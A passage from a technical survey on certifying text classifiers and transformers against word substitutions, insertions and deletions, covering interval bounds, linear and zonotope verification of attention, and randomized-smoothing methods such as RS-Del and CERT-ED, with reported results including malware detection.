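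Jia and colleagues widened the boxes gradually from zero, as Gowal and colleagues did for images, so that the network first learns to classify and then adapts to larger and larger boxes. They also increased κ from zero over the same period. At a fraction ε of the full width, each limit of a box lies that fraction of the way from the original word's coordinate to the limit's final position. In the example, the lowest margin is 0.25 at ε = 0.5 and falls below zero only at about ε = 0.65.

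They tested both schedules on 1,000 reviews. Using full boxes from the start while κ grew lowered certified accuracy from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN and from 62.5% to 43.7% for the LSTM. Keeping κ fixed while the boxes grew worked slightly better than increasing both. The LSTM reached 62.0% with neither schedule, so full boxes hurt it mainly when κ was growing. Huang and colleagues fixed the size of the perturbation set at three replacements and gradually raised the weight of the robust loss from 0 to 0.75.

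The word vectors have to change during training too. Jia and colleagues start from GloVe, a set of pretrained vectors, and pass each one through a trainable linear layer and a ReLU before drawing the box. Training can then arrange the vectors so that a box fits each group of synonyms closely, as the sum of coordinates did in the example. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy. Robust training made the box narrower than with the original vectors for 78.2% of words that had synonyms, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training.

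Huang and colleagues also replaced GloVe vectors with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. This increased the certified share by up to 33.2 percentage points, even for a network with ordinary training.

Training could also raise certified accuracy by making the network rely on words missing from the counter-fitted vocabulary, which the attacker cannot replace. Jia and colleagues noticed this and deleted those words from the reviews. Training probably still pushes the network to rely on the 24,389 words that are in the vocabulary but have no neighbours.

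### Accuracy when any word can change

The next table shows the results on IMDB and SNLI. In SNLI, the network decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker can change only the second sentence. The first number in each cell is the accuracy under a genetic attack, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising texts, and the second is the certified accuracy. Data augmentation adds four randomly altered copies of each training text.

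| Data and network | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged vectors | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed vectors | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

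The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. After certified training the two differ by less than three percentage points, so the bounds are tight for these networks. For the other networks, certified accuracy is a poor guide to robust accuracy. On SNLI, data augmentation did almost as well under attack as certified training, probably because the sentences are short and randomly altered copies cover more of the possible substitutions than they do for IMDB reviews, which can be hundreds of words long.

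Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the summed-vector model on SNLI. The certified CNN reached only 86% on its training reviews, below the ordinary CNN's 89% on new reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

When the attack succeeded against the certified CNN, the network's confidence in the correct class had exceeded 70% on the original text in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. The attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed completely.

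Certified training took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### Comparison with an exhaustive check

When a text is short and only a few replacements are allowed, one can run the network on every permitted version. Huang and colleagues did this for SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a collection of news articles. An SST sentence had at most 5,136 versions with three word replacements and about 1.4 million with three character changes. On AG News, they could check only two changes.

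Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip (an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements), and accuracy under the exhaustive check.

| Data and changes | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 characters | 79.8% / 36.5% / 10.3% | 79.8% / 37.8% / 13.7% | 79.0% / 74.9% / 25.8% | 74.2% / 73.1% / 73.1% |
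| SST, 3 words | 84.8% / 71.3% / 69.8% | 85.4% / 72.7% / 71.6% | 85.0% / 76.8% / 74.6% | 81.7% / 77.2% / 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 characters | 89.5% / 75.4% / 65.1% | 88.4% / 77.5% / 72.0% | 90.5% / 85.5% / 81.6% | 87.6% / 87.1% / 87.1% |

Adversarial training on SST characters gave 74.9% accuracy against HotFlip, but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check. HotFlip also missed simple word attacks. For example, one network changed its prediction from negative to positive when "fails loudly" became "fails aloud".

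For word replacements on SST, certified training had only a small advantage over adversarial training. It raised exhaustively checked accuracy by 1.9 percentage points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.3. Its advantage was much larger for character replacements, where the attacker had far more options.

Both groups used shallow networks, and Huang and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen with more layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable certificate for BERT, a deep pretrained language model, because their width grows exponentially with depth. If each of twelve layers doubled the width, the final intervals would be 4,096 times as wide as the initial ones. Methods that take a vote over randomly chosen synonyms avoid this problem.

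### Insertions, deletions and swaps

The box needs a fixed position for each word. If the attacker deletes the second word, every later word moves forward, so the box for each position would also have to include words from neighbouring positions. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) solved this problem for LSTMs with a method called ARC, in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*.

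ARC describes an attack as a set of small programs, written in a language from *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. Each program has a function that matches a group of words, a function that lists possible replacements, and a limit on how many times the attacker may use it. A deletion program can match "to" or "the" and return nothing. A swap program matches two adjacent words and returns them in reverse order. An insertion program can match one word and return it twice.

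Take the text "to the movie". The attacker may delete "to" or "the" once, and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" once. This allows nine texts. ARC sorts them by the programs that the attacker has used:

- neither program, one text
- one deletion, two texts
- one replacement, two texts
- one deletion and one replacement, four texts

Deleting one of the first two words leaves a text that begins with either "the" or "to". ARC draws one box around the two different LSTM states that result. To cover the four texts with both a deletion and a substitution, ARC also draws a box around the vectors of "film" and "movies" and runs the LSTM once on the two boxes.

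ARC moves through the text in this way, keeping a separate box for each combination of programs used so far. It computes each new box from earlier ones. For example, to handle a swap, it starts from the box two words back and reads the two words in reverse order. The number of LSTM steps grows linearly with the text's length, even though the number of possible texts can grow exponentially.

Merging states makes the bound looser. If one number in the state lies between 1 and 2 for some texts and between 10 and 12 for others, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12 and includes values no text produces. To limit this effect, Zhang and colleagues train the network with the bound, as with synonyms. ARC also works for LSTMs that read in both directions or follow a sentence's grammatical tree.

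ARC's computation grows with the product of the limits on how many times the attacker can use each kind of change, so it is practical when there are few kinds and the limits are low. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, object that ARC is effective only for up to two word replacements and much weaker beyond that.

### Growth bounds

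Bouri and Saoud propose a cheaper alternative to intervals. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input coordinate j, an upper limit on how fast the output can change with that coordinate. If an attacker changes each coordinate by δ_j, output i changes by at most

Σⱼ M_ij |δ_j|.

Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to its input. For a bidirectional LSTM, one pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

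The inequality is correct but can be very loose. In the example with "great film", every entry of M is 1. Replacing both words changes the four coordinates by 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, so the bound allows the margin to fall by 3.1, from 1.1 to −2.0. The box gave −0.6, and the true minimum is 0.8. The growth bound ignores the direction of each change, so a gain in one coordinate cannot offset a loss in another.

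Bouri and Saoud do not report how many predictions their bound certifies. They describe 84.3% on IMDB as certified robust accuracy, but their results table lists it as an LSTM's accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches for harmful combinations of word replacements. Under another attack, PWWS, the same LSTM's accuracy was 76.8%. All their other robustness figures, including 90.6% for a BERT model, are also accuracies under attack.

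The computed matrix is not enough for a certificate. For the LSTM, it covers only the last step in each direction, so by itself it does not bound the effect of replacing an earlier word. For the CNN, it leaves out the final classification layer.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a penalty on curvature, the rate at which the network's sensitivity changes. They bound the change in an output by the earlier sum plus a curvature term. They say this gives tighter certificates, but the earlier sum is already a valid bound, and adding a term that is never negative cannot tighten it. The result would be useful if the first term used the network's sensitivity at the original text instead of an upper bound over all texts.

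The penalty could still make networks more robust in practice, but the published comparison does not show this. Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The figures for the 2025 method, which they repeat from the earlier paper, appear to count all sampled texts. Multiplying Bouri and colleagues' figures by the network's ordinary accuracy makes the two sets roughly comparable. The table gives the adjusted figures for the PSO attack on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics.

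| Data and network | 2025 method, ordinary accuracy | 2025 method, under attack | 2026 method, ordinary accuracy | 2026 method, under attack as reported | 2026 method, under attack, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Yahoo!, CNN | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Yahoo!, LSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 60% |

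On this measure, the 2026 method is less accurate than its predecessor in every row, and the same is true for the paper's two other attacks. The 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers is also an accuracy under attack, although Bouri and colleagues call it certified.

### Do the lists contain the right words?

A synonym list can include words that change the meaning. The attacks that Jia and colleagues published contain many examples, even though the texts passed both filters. "Badly written" became "desperately written", "incredible" became "unthinkable", and "bad" became "wicked", which can be praise in informal English. Some replacements also break the grammar. If a substitution changes the verdict of a review, certifying that the model's prediction stays the same rewards over-robustness, as can happen on graphs.

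Jia and colleagues reply that people judged the texts altered by Alzantot and colleagues' attack to be similar to the originals and to keep their labels. This supports the lists in general, but the judges saw particular texts that an attack had found, while a certificate covers every combination of substitutions, including reviews in which almost every word is slightly wrong. The certificate is still valid if a list is too broad, because it covers all the genuine synonyms on the list. The unsuitable words mainly make the certificate harder to obtain and probably reduce accuracy on unaltered text somewhat.

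Missing replacements are a more serious problem for a defender, because the certificate does not cover them. About half of the words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no permitted replacement. In Huang and colleagues' tests on SST, replacing at most one word gave no more than 49 versions of any sentence. Neither method covers a paraphrase that rearranges a sentence, such as changing "the plot bored me" to "I was bored by the plot".

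Bouri and Saoud add that real attackers do not have to use the defender's list. A defender can respond with a longer list, and Jia and colleagues did something similar by training against all neighbours and applying the language-model filter only in testing. There is also some evidence that the robustness extends beyond the list. In Bouri and Saoud's tests, a CNN trained with intervals kept about 76% accuracy under three attacks that normally take their synonyms from different sources. But Bouri and Saoud describe a single list of neighbours for their experiments, so the attacks may have been limited to it.

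ARC can cover some rewordings that a synonym list cannot, but only those that can be written as short local edits. This excludes free paraphrases, so Jia and colleagues call robustness to word substitutions necessary but not sufficient for understanding language.

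## Recurrent networks and transformers: tighter bounds layer by layer

Interval bounds soon become useless on an ordinary recurrent network or transformer, because they ignore the links between values inside the network. Later methods keep some of these links by bounding each value with linear functions of the altered word vectors.

### How intervals widen

A recurrent network such as an LSTM updates its state after every word. Suppose the state consists of two numbers a and b, each between −1 and 1, and every step replaces them with (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. This rotates the point (a, b) by 45 degrees, so the set of possible states never grows. But each step makes the intervals that bound a and b √2 times as wide, so after 20 words they are 1,024 times too wide.

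A transformer processes all the words together and passes information between them through attention. For each word, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score word j for word i, it multiplies i's query by j's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. The softmax then turns the scores s₁, …, s_n for word i into positive weights that add up to 1:

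a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n)).

The layer's output for word i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. An altered word makes its query, key and value uncertain, so the layer multiplies uncertain numbers together and then divides by an uncertain sum.

Suppose two words both have scores between 0 and 1. Each exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, and their sum lies between 2 and 5.44. Dividing the first interval by the second gives a weight between 0.18 and 1.36, but the true weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73 because the numerator is also part of the denominator.

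### Linear bounds on a product

If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, then two planes lie below their product and two lie above it:

max(l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y, u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y) ≤ xy ≤ min(u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y, l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y).

The certificate for altered edges in GCNs used the same bounds. They are useful here because x and y often depend on the same word. Suppose an attacker can shift one coordinate of a word's vector by d, between −0.5 and 0.5, so that a query coordinate is x = 1 + d and a key coordinate is y = 1 − d. Their product is 1 − d², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Interval bounds on the product run from 0.25 to 2.25. Both lower planes give 0.75 because d cancels. The upper planes give 1.25 + d and 1.25 − d, each of which can reach 1.75.

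### Recurrent networks and speech

An LSTM multiplies pairs of values that are each nonlinear functions of uncertain inputs. *POPQORN* (Ko et al., 2019), the first general framework for verifying recurrent networks, bounds these products with planes. It covers simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and the related GRUs, and was applied to images, text and speech. It searches for each plane by gradient descent, which is slow.

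Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed a faster verifier called PROVER in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. To place a plane below a curved surface, PROVER samples points on the surface, fits a plane closely beneath them and then lowers it until it lies below the whole surface. It only has to check the edges of the input region and the points where the derivative is zero, because by Fermat's theorem a smooth function can reach an extreme value only there. PROVER also keeps several planes for each unit and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best certifies the prediction.

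Ryou and colleagues were the first to certify speech classifiers, using PROVER. These classifiers usually convert a recording into the strengths of its frequencies before passing it to the network. Ryou and colleagues also bounded this preprocessing, so the certificate covers changes to the recording itself. An attacker can add faint noise to a recording, so a small ball around the recording is a realistic perturbation set. PROVER also certified image and motion-sensor classifiers that earlier methods could not handle.

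### Carrying linear bounds through attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers. It considers an attacker who can move the vectors of one or two words by a distance of at most r.

Each query and key coordinate has a lower and an upper bound that is linear in the shifted word vectors. To bound an attention score s, Shi and colleagues place one plane below and one above each product of a query and a key coordinate, substitute the linear bounds into these planes, and add up the results. They then bound exp(s) with one straight line below and one above, and do the same for the reciprocal of the sum of the exponentials. They use planes again to bound the product of exp(s) and this reciprocal, which is the attention weight, and the product of the weight and the value vector.

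The final lower bound on the margin has the form m₀ + g·d, where d is now the shift of the whole word vector. Within a Euclidean ball of radius r, its lowest value is m₀ − r‖g‖. The planes depend on r, so finding the largest certified radius means repeating the calculation for several radii.

Substituting bounds backwards through the layers makes them tighter, as in the polyhedral method for GCNs. In attention, however, every word depends on every other word, so this is slow for long texts. Shi and colleagues pass bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards through the rest. On a small network for Yelp, a collection of business reviews, this combination took 26 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.946. Working backwards throughout took 140 seconds and gave a radius of 0.947, while working forwards throughout took 12 seconds and gave 0.599.

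Shi and colleagues mainly tested transformers with up to three layers, which they trained from scratch to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives average Euclidean radii over the possible positions in ten correctly classified texts. Its last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the prediction when it replaces the original.

| Data and layers | Intervals, one word | Linear bounds, one word | Linear bounds, two words | Nearest harmful word |
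|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 0.290 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 0.078 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 0.035 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.229 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.149 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer reduced the radius certified by interval bounds by a factor of at least 300, but reduced the radius certified by linear bounds by a factor of no more than about three. The gap between the linear radius and the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction is not all due to loose bounds, because a point that matches no word may change the prediction at a shorter distance.

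Shi and colleagues also changed the networks to make them easier to verify. Transformers normally rescale each word's numbers between layers by dividing by their standard deviation. Leaving out this division tightened the bounds and hardly affected accuracy, but the certificates apply to a slightly simplified design.

The certified radii also indicate which words matter most to a prediction. On SST, where people have rated how positive or negative each word is, the words with the smallest radii had stronger ratings than those picked out by gradients. The words with the largest radii were almost all neutral.

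### Zonotopes and shared uncertainty

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes to track how values depend on each other. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can range from −1 to 1. When two values contain the same symbol, changing that symbol moves both, in the same direction or in opposite directions.

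In the product example, d = 0.5ε, so x = 1 + 0.5ε and y = 1 − 0.5ε share the symbol ε. Multiplying them gives 1 − 0.25ε², because the linear terms cancel. Since ε² lies between 0 and 1, the product's exact range is 0.75 to 1. A zonotope can only contain linear terms, so the verifier represents the result as 0.875 + 0.125ε′, with a new symbol ε′.

Linear steps lose no precision. In the rotation example, a and b start as two separate symbols and return to those same two symbols after eight steps. Nonlinear steps add new symbols, which slow down later steps, so verifiers remove some symbols along the way, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

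Independent symbols describe a box, which suits a set of synonyms but not a ball. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Bonaert and colleagues' verifier, DeepT, therefore adds a group of symbols with a joint limit on their size, forming what they call a multi-norm zonotope.

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. Later papers differ on how DeepT compares with Shi and colleagues' method. *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepT as more precise but slower, while *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as more efficient but no more precise. The two papers may be comparing DeepT with different versions of Shi and colleagues' method,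 since the version that works backwards throughout is tighter and much slower than the mixed version.

DeepT also certified transformers against synonym attacks in which every word of a long text may change. Replacing words with synonyms is closer to what an attacker can do than moving one word's vector within a ball. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on texts for which checking every combination of synonyms would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. The published code, eth-sri's *DeepT*, needs a graphics card with 11 GB of memory for the basic experiments and 24 GB for all of them.

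### Tighter bounds for softmax and products

Both Shi and colleagues and DeepT bound the softmax piece by piece. Zhang and colleagues object that this discards the links between its inputs, and that the resulting errors accumulate over the layers. They divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_j), which gives

a_j = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(s_k − s_j)), summed over all other words k.

This weight rises with s_j and falls with every other score, so its extremes occur at the ends of the score intervals. In the two-word example, this gives the true range of 0.27 to 0.73. Zhang and colleagues built linear bounds from this formula and certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as those of the mixed method, in similar time. They also certified balls around three or more words.

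Bounding each weight separately still gives a looser bound than necessary, because it ignores that the weights must add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) bounds the whole weighted sum instead. Suppose three words would contribute −1, 0 and 2 to the margin, and each score lies between 0 and 1. The worst case raises the scores of the most harmful words to 1 and lowers the rest to 0, so the only choice is how many to raise. Raising none gives 0.33, raising one gives −0.15, raising two gives −0.11 and raising all three gives 0.33, so the exact minimum is −0.15. For n words, there are n + 1 cases to check instead of 2ⁿ.

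Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that no method can obtain a better bound than theirs from the score intervals and contributions alone. They tested their bound on small image transformers. It raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 46.5% to 92.5% when the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with images cut into 49 patches and brightness changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits, 16 patches and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. All these networks had a single attention block, so the tests do not show how the gains carry over to deeper networks.

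Other improvements tighten the bounds on the products. Any weighted average of two valid upper planes is also a valid upper plane, and it can give a tighter bound. In the earlier example, the upper planes 1.25 + d and 1.25 − d can each reach 1.75, but their average is always 1.25. Huang, Wei and colleagues therefore choose the weights by gradient descent to maximise the lower bound on the margin. For three-layer networks, this increased the average Euclidean radius from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. Checking one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for fixed planes, and finding the largest radius took about 15 checks.

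*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same mixtures differently. It expresses the lower of the two upper planes with a ReLU, then applies the usual linear bounds for ReLUs. With six layers, its optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the mixed method did, but it made little difference with one layer.

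### A ball around a word vector and a change to a text

Writers change text by replacing whole words, so they cannot move a word's vector by an arbitrary distance such as 0.07. Liu, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge that a ball around the vector may contain few meaningful words. Increasing the radius from 0.130 to 0.142 therefore helps a defender only if the vector of a possible replacement lies between those two distances from the original word's vector.

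A defender can check exactly whether replacing one word can change the prediction, without certifying a ball, by running the network on every possible replacement. Shi and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary this way to find the nearest harmful words. With 30,000 words and 32 positions, the check takes just under a million runs. Checking every pair of replacements would take about 450 billion, so a proof would save a great deal of computation. But the certified radius for two words in the three-layer Yelp network is only 0.035, about a thirtieth of the distance to the nearest single word that changes the prediction.

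Balls also keep the number and order of the words fixed. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that the certificates of Shi and colleagues and DeepT therefore do not cover insertions, deletions and swaps. ARC covers such edits, but only for recurrent networks such as LSTMs. The 2024 paper aims to cover them for decoder-only transformers, the kind used in most chatbots, where each word receives information only from itself and earlier words.

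Synonym sets match real attacks better than balls do. Liu, Zhang and Zhao suggest combining their bounds with boxes drawn around meaningful words. Their tests, like those of Huang, Wei and colleagues, measure the radii of certified balls, so the larger radii do not show how many more synonym attacks the new bounds could rule out.

### How large a transformer can be verified

The largest networks that Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested had six layers, a hidden size of 512 and roughly nine million weights, not counting the word vectors. On SST, finding the largest certified radius for one word took an average of 11 seconds with fixed planes and 16 minutes with optimised ones. For TinyBERT, a four-layer compressed version of BERT, it took 4 seconds with fixed planes and almost 5 minutes with optimised ones. The standard version of BERT has twelve layers with about 85 million weights, and large language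 models have billions.

Shi and colleagues left out BERT in 2020 because they could not obtain tight bounds for it. Huang, Wei and colleagues also did not test larger pretrained networks, citing the limits of current techniques and of their graphics cards. Running time is only part of the problem, since a verifier can finish quickly and still fail to certify anything.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of this with a four-layer transformer that uses only 32 numbers per word. For changes of up to 0.005, passing zonotopes through the network layer by layer certified 12.5% of the tested cases at the third layer and none at the fourth. Approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear function recovered every case. However, this method estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points, which may miss the largest error, so its results are not strict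 proofs.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods of this kind still work only for small networks, though it predicts that they will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *BEAVER* (2025) provides a different kind of guarantee for large language models. It explores a model's possible responses to a given prompt and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response satisfies a chosen rule. These bounds apply only to that exact prompt, so they no longer hold if an attacker changes a word.

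## Votes over masked, replaced or deleted text

Layer-by-layer proofs have so far worked only for small transformers, but randomized smoothing works for a network of any size. On text, the random step can mask words, replace them with similar words or delete them, and this choice determines which attacks the proof covers.

### When the altered words disappear

Suppose an attacker replaces r words of a text, and each random copy shows only a few words and masks the rest. In some copies, the mask hides every replaced word. Such a copy is the same whether it came from the clean or the altered text, so the network gives the same answer.

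Let Δ be the probability that at least one replaced word stays visible. As in message-interception smoothing on graphs, the winning class loses at most a share Δ of the votes and a rival gains at most Δ, so the prediction holds if the winner leads by more than 2Δ.

Zeng and colleagues applied it to text in 2021 with RanMASK, an adaptation of randomized ablation that masks a fixed share of the words. If a text has n words and k of them stay visible, then

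Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a text of 50 words with 45 masked, Δ is 0.42 for five replaced words and 0.49 for six. A class with 95% of the votes keeps at least 53% after five replacements, so the certificate covers five. After six it might keep only 46%.

RanMASK needs no list of synonyms, because a masked word cannot affect the vote, whatever the attacker wrote there. But the certificate also covers replacements that change the meaning, which rewards over-robustness. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "He likes cat", which differs by one word from "He hates cat".

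### Votes over random synonyms

SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu published in 2020, covers only replacements from a synonym list. It replaces every word in each copy of the text with a random member of that word's list of similar words, instead of masking words.

The clean and altered texts can still produce the same copy, because synonyms have overlapping lists. Suppose "great" and "fine" each have a list of ten words, and eight words are on both. The random draws can be paired so that both texts receive the same word 80% of the time. If the attacker makes two substitutions with this much overlap, the copies agree at both positions with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so Δ is 0.36. A class with 95% of the votes on the clean text then keeps at least 59% on the altered one. With three such substitutions, Δ rises to 0.49 and the guaranteed share falls to 46%, so the certificate fails.

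If two synonyms have identical lists, swapping them has no effect on the vote. SAFER can therefore certify a text even when the attacker may replace every word, if most of the lists overlap almost completely. Longer lists make this easier, but they also add words that fit the text less well, so the network has to classify less natural copies of the text.

Text-CRS (2023) extended voting to reordering, insertion and deletion. It treats each operation as rearranging positions and changing word vectors. An insertion, for example, puts a new word into an empty position and moves it into place. The random noise therefore both shuffles positions and disturbs vectors. Each certificate covers one type of operation and limits how much the vectors can change, so it leaves out many texts that are only one edit away. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) concludes that for texts of more than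 two words, Text-CRS certifies an edit distance of zero.

### Deleting words at random

Masking fails if an attacker inserts even one word. Changing "the plot bored me" to "frankly the plot bored me" moves every original word by one position. A masked copy also has the same length as its text, so no copy of the four-word sentence can match a copy of the five-word one.

*RS-Del* instead deletes each word with probability p and closes the gaps. Deleting "the" and "bored" from the clean sentence leaves "plot me". The altered sentence is reduced to the same two words if the noise also deletes "frankly". Although the noise only deletes words, the certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions.

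The proof uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If the attacker changes "the plot bored me" to "frankly the story bored me", the longest common subsequence is "the bored me". Suppose p = 0.9 and the winning class has 95% of the votes on the clean text.

- The noise deletes "plot" from 90% of the clean copies. The winning class loses at most 10 percentage points when the count leaves out the other copies, so at least 85% of all clean copies lack "plot" and vote for it.
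- Among the clean copies without "plot", its share is therefore at least 0.85/0.9 = 94.4%.
- The noise deletes both "frankly" and "story" from 81% of the altered copies. What remains is a random part of "the bored me", with the same distribution as in the clean copies without "plot".
- The vote on the altered text is therefore at least 0.81 × 0.944 = 76.5%.

For a clean text of n words, an altered text of m words and a longest common subsequence of l words, the same steps turn a vote of v into at least

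p^(m − n) × (v − 1 + p^(n − l)).

The next table applies this formula to r edits, again with p = 0.9 and v = 0.95.

| Edits to the text | Lower bound on the vote | Largest r that keeps the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | v − 1 + p^r | 5 |
| Insertions | v × p^r | 6 |
| Deletions | 1 − (1 − v)/p^r | 21 |
| Any mixture | v − 1 + p^r | 5 |

After five substitutions the bound is 0.95 − 1 + 0.59 = 0.54, and after six it is 0.48. Substitutions are the most harmful edits, so their bound also holds for any mixture of edits. The bounds for insertions and deletions are the same as those for added and removed edges under deletion noise. The certificate for deletions is again much stronger than the one for insertions, and a defender needs it against inserted words.

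The formula also covers rearrangements. If an attacker moves one word, the other words keep their order, so the move weakens the guarantee no more than a substitution does, even though it counts as two edits. The certificate for five edits therefore also covers moving any five words.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose. "Great film" and "film great" can both shrink to "great" or to "film", but the proof counts only one of these shared results. The usual way to find the least favourable classifier requires the exact probability of every possible copy, and they found this too difficult because different deletions can leave the same text.

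### Malware detection

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where attackers have a clear reason to evade the classifier and can insert bytes as well as overwrite them. Their base classifier was MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes. Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one byte.

The table shows the results on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. For each deletion rate, the last column gives the radius that a unanimous vote would allow, which is the largest r for which p^r is at least one half.

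| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

For the typical file, the vote was almost unanimous, and only the deletion rate limited the certified radius. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a 250,000-byte file keeps about 1,250 bytes, which was enough for the network to recognise most malware. Huang and colleagues certified 91% accuracy against 128 edits at that rate. Checking every file within 128 edits would take more than 10^308 runs of the network, while the vote takes a few thousand.

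Deletion reduced accuracy more on VTFeed, a second collection of Windows programs, from 98.9% to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97% and to 86.9% at 99%.

Most attackers want malware to look harmless, and few want the reverse. A defender can therefore flag a file even if only a minority of its copies look malicious. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a file whose copies are all classified as malware withstands 459 edits if 10% of the votes are enough to flag it, compared with 138 if half are needed. By adjusting this threshold, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy.

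The median certified radius was 137 bytes, only about 0.06% of the file size. Huang and colleagues point out that small edits still matter, because fewer than 128 bytes trigger 83% of the matches in a widely used set of hand-written detection rules. But the certificate does not cover an attacker who can pad a file with thousands of bytes, and four of the six published attacks they tested made far more edits than it covers. Of the six attacks, four still succeeded less often against the smoothed detector than against the ordinary one, which is useful evidence but not a guarantee.

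### Training on what is left of a text

As with noisy graphs, the base classifier has to train on texts with the same kind of random masking or deletion, redrawn each time, while keeping their original labels. *CERT-ED* uses this method to fine-tune RoBERTa, a pretrained language model about the size of BERT.

*CERT-ED* also extends the deletion certificate to more than two classes by using the top class's lead over the runner-up. The condition is the same as for masking, with Δ = 1 − p^r. Suppose a news article receives 70% of the votes for "sport" and 10% for the next topic, with p = 0.9. The lead of 60 percentage points certifies three edits. A rule that requires "sport" to keep more than half of the votes would certify only two.

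The next table compares RanMASK and CERT-ED on topic classification (AG News), film reviews (IMDB), spam detection (SpamAssassin) and unreliable or satirical news (LUN and SatNews). For each smoothed model, it gives the accuracy and the median certified radius in words. The experiments used 1,000 copies to choose the class and 4,000 to certify it, with 95% confidence.

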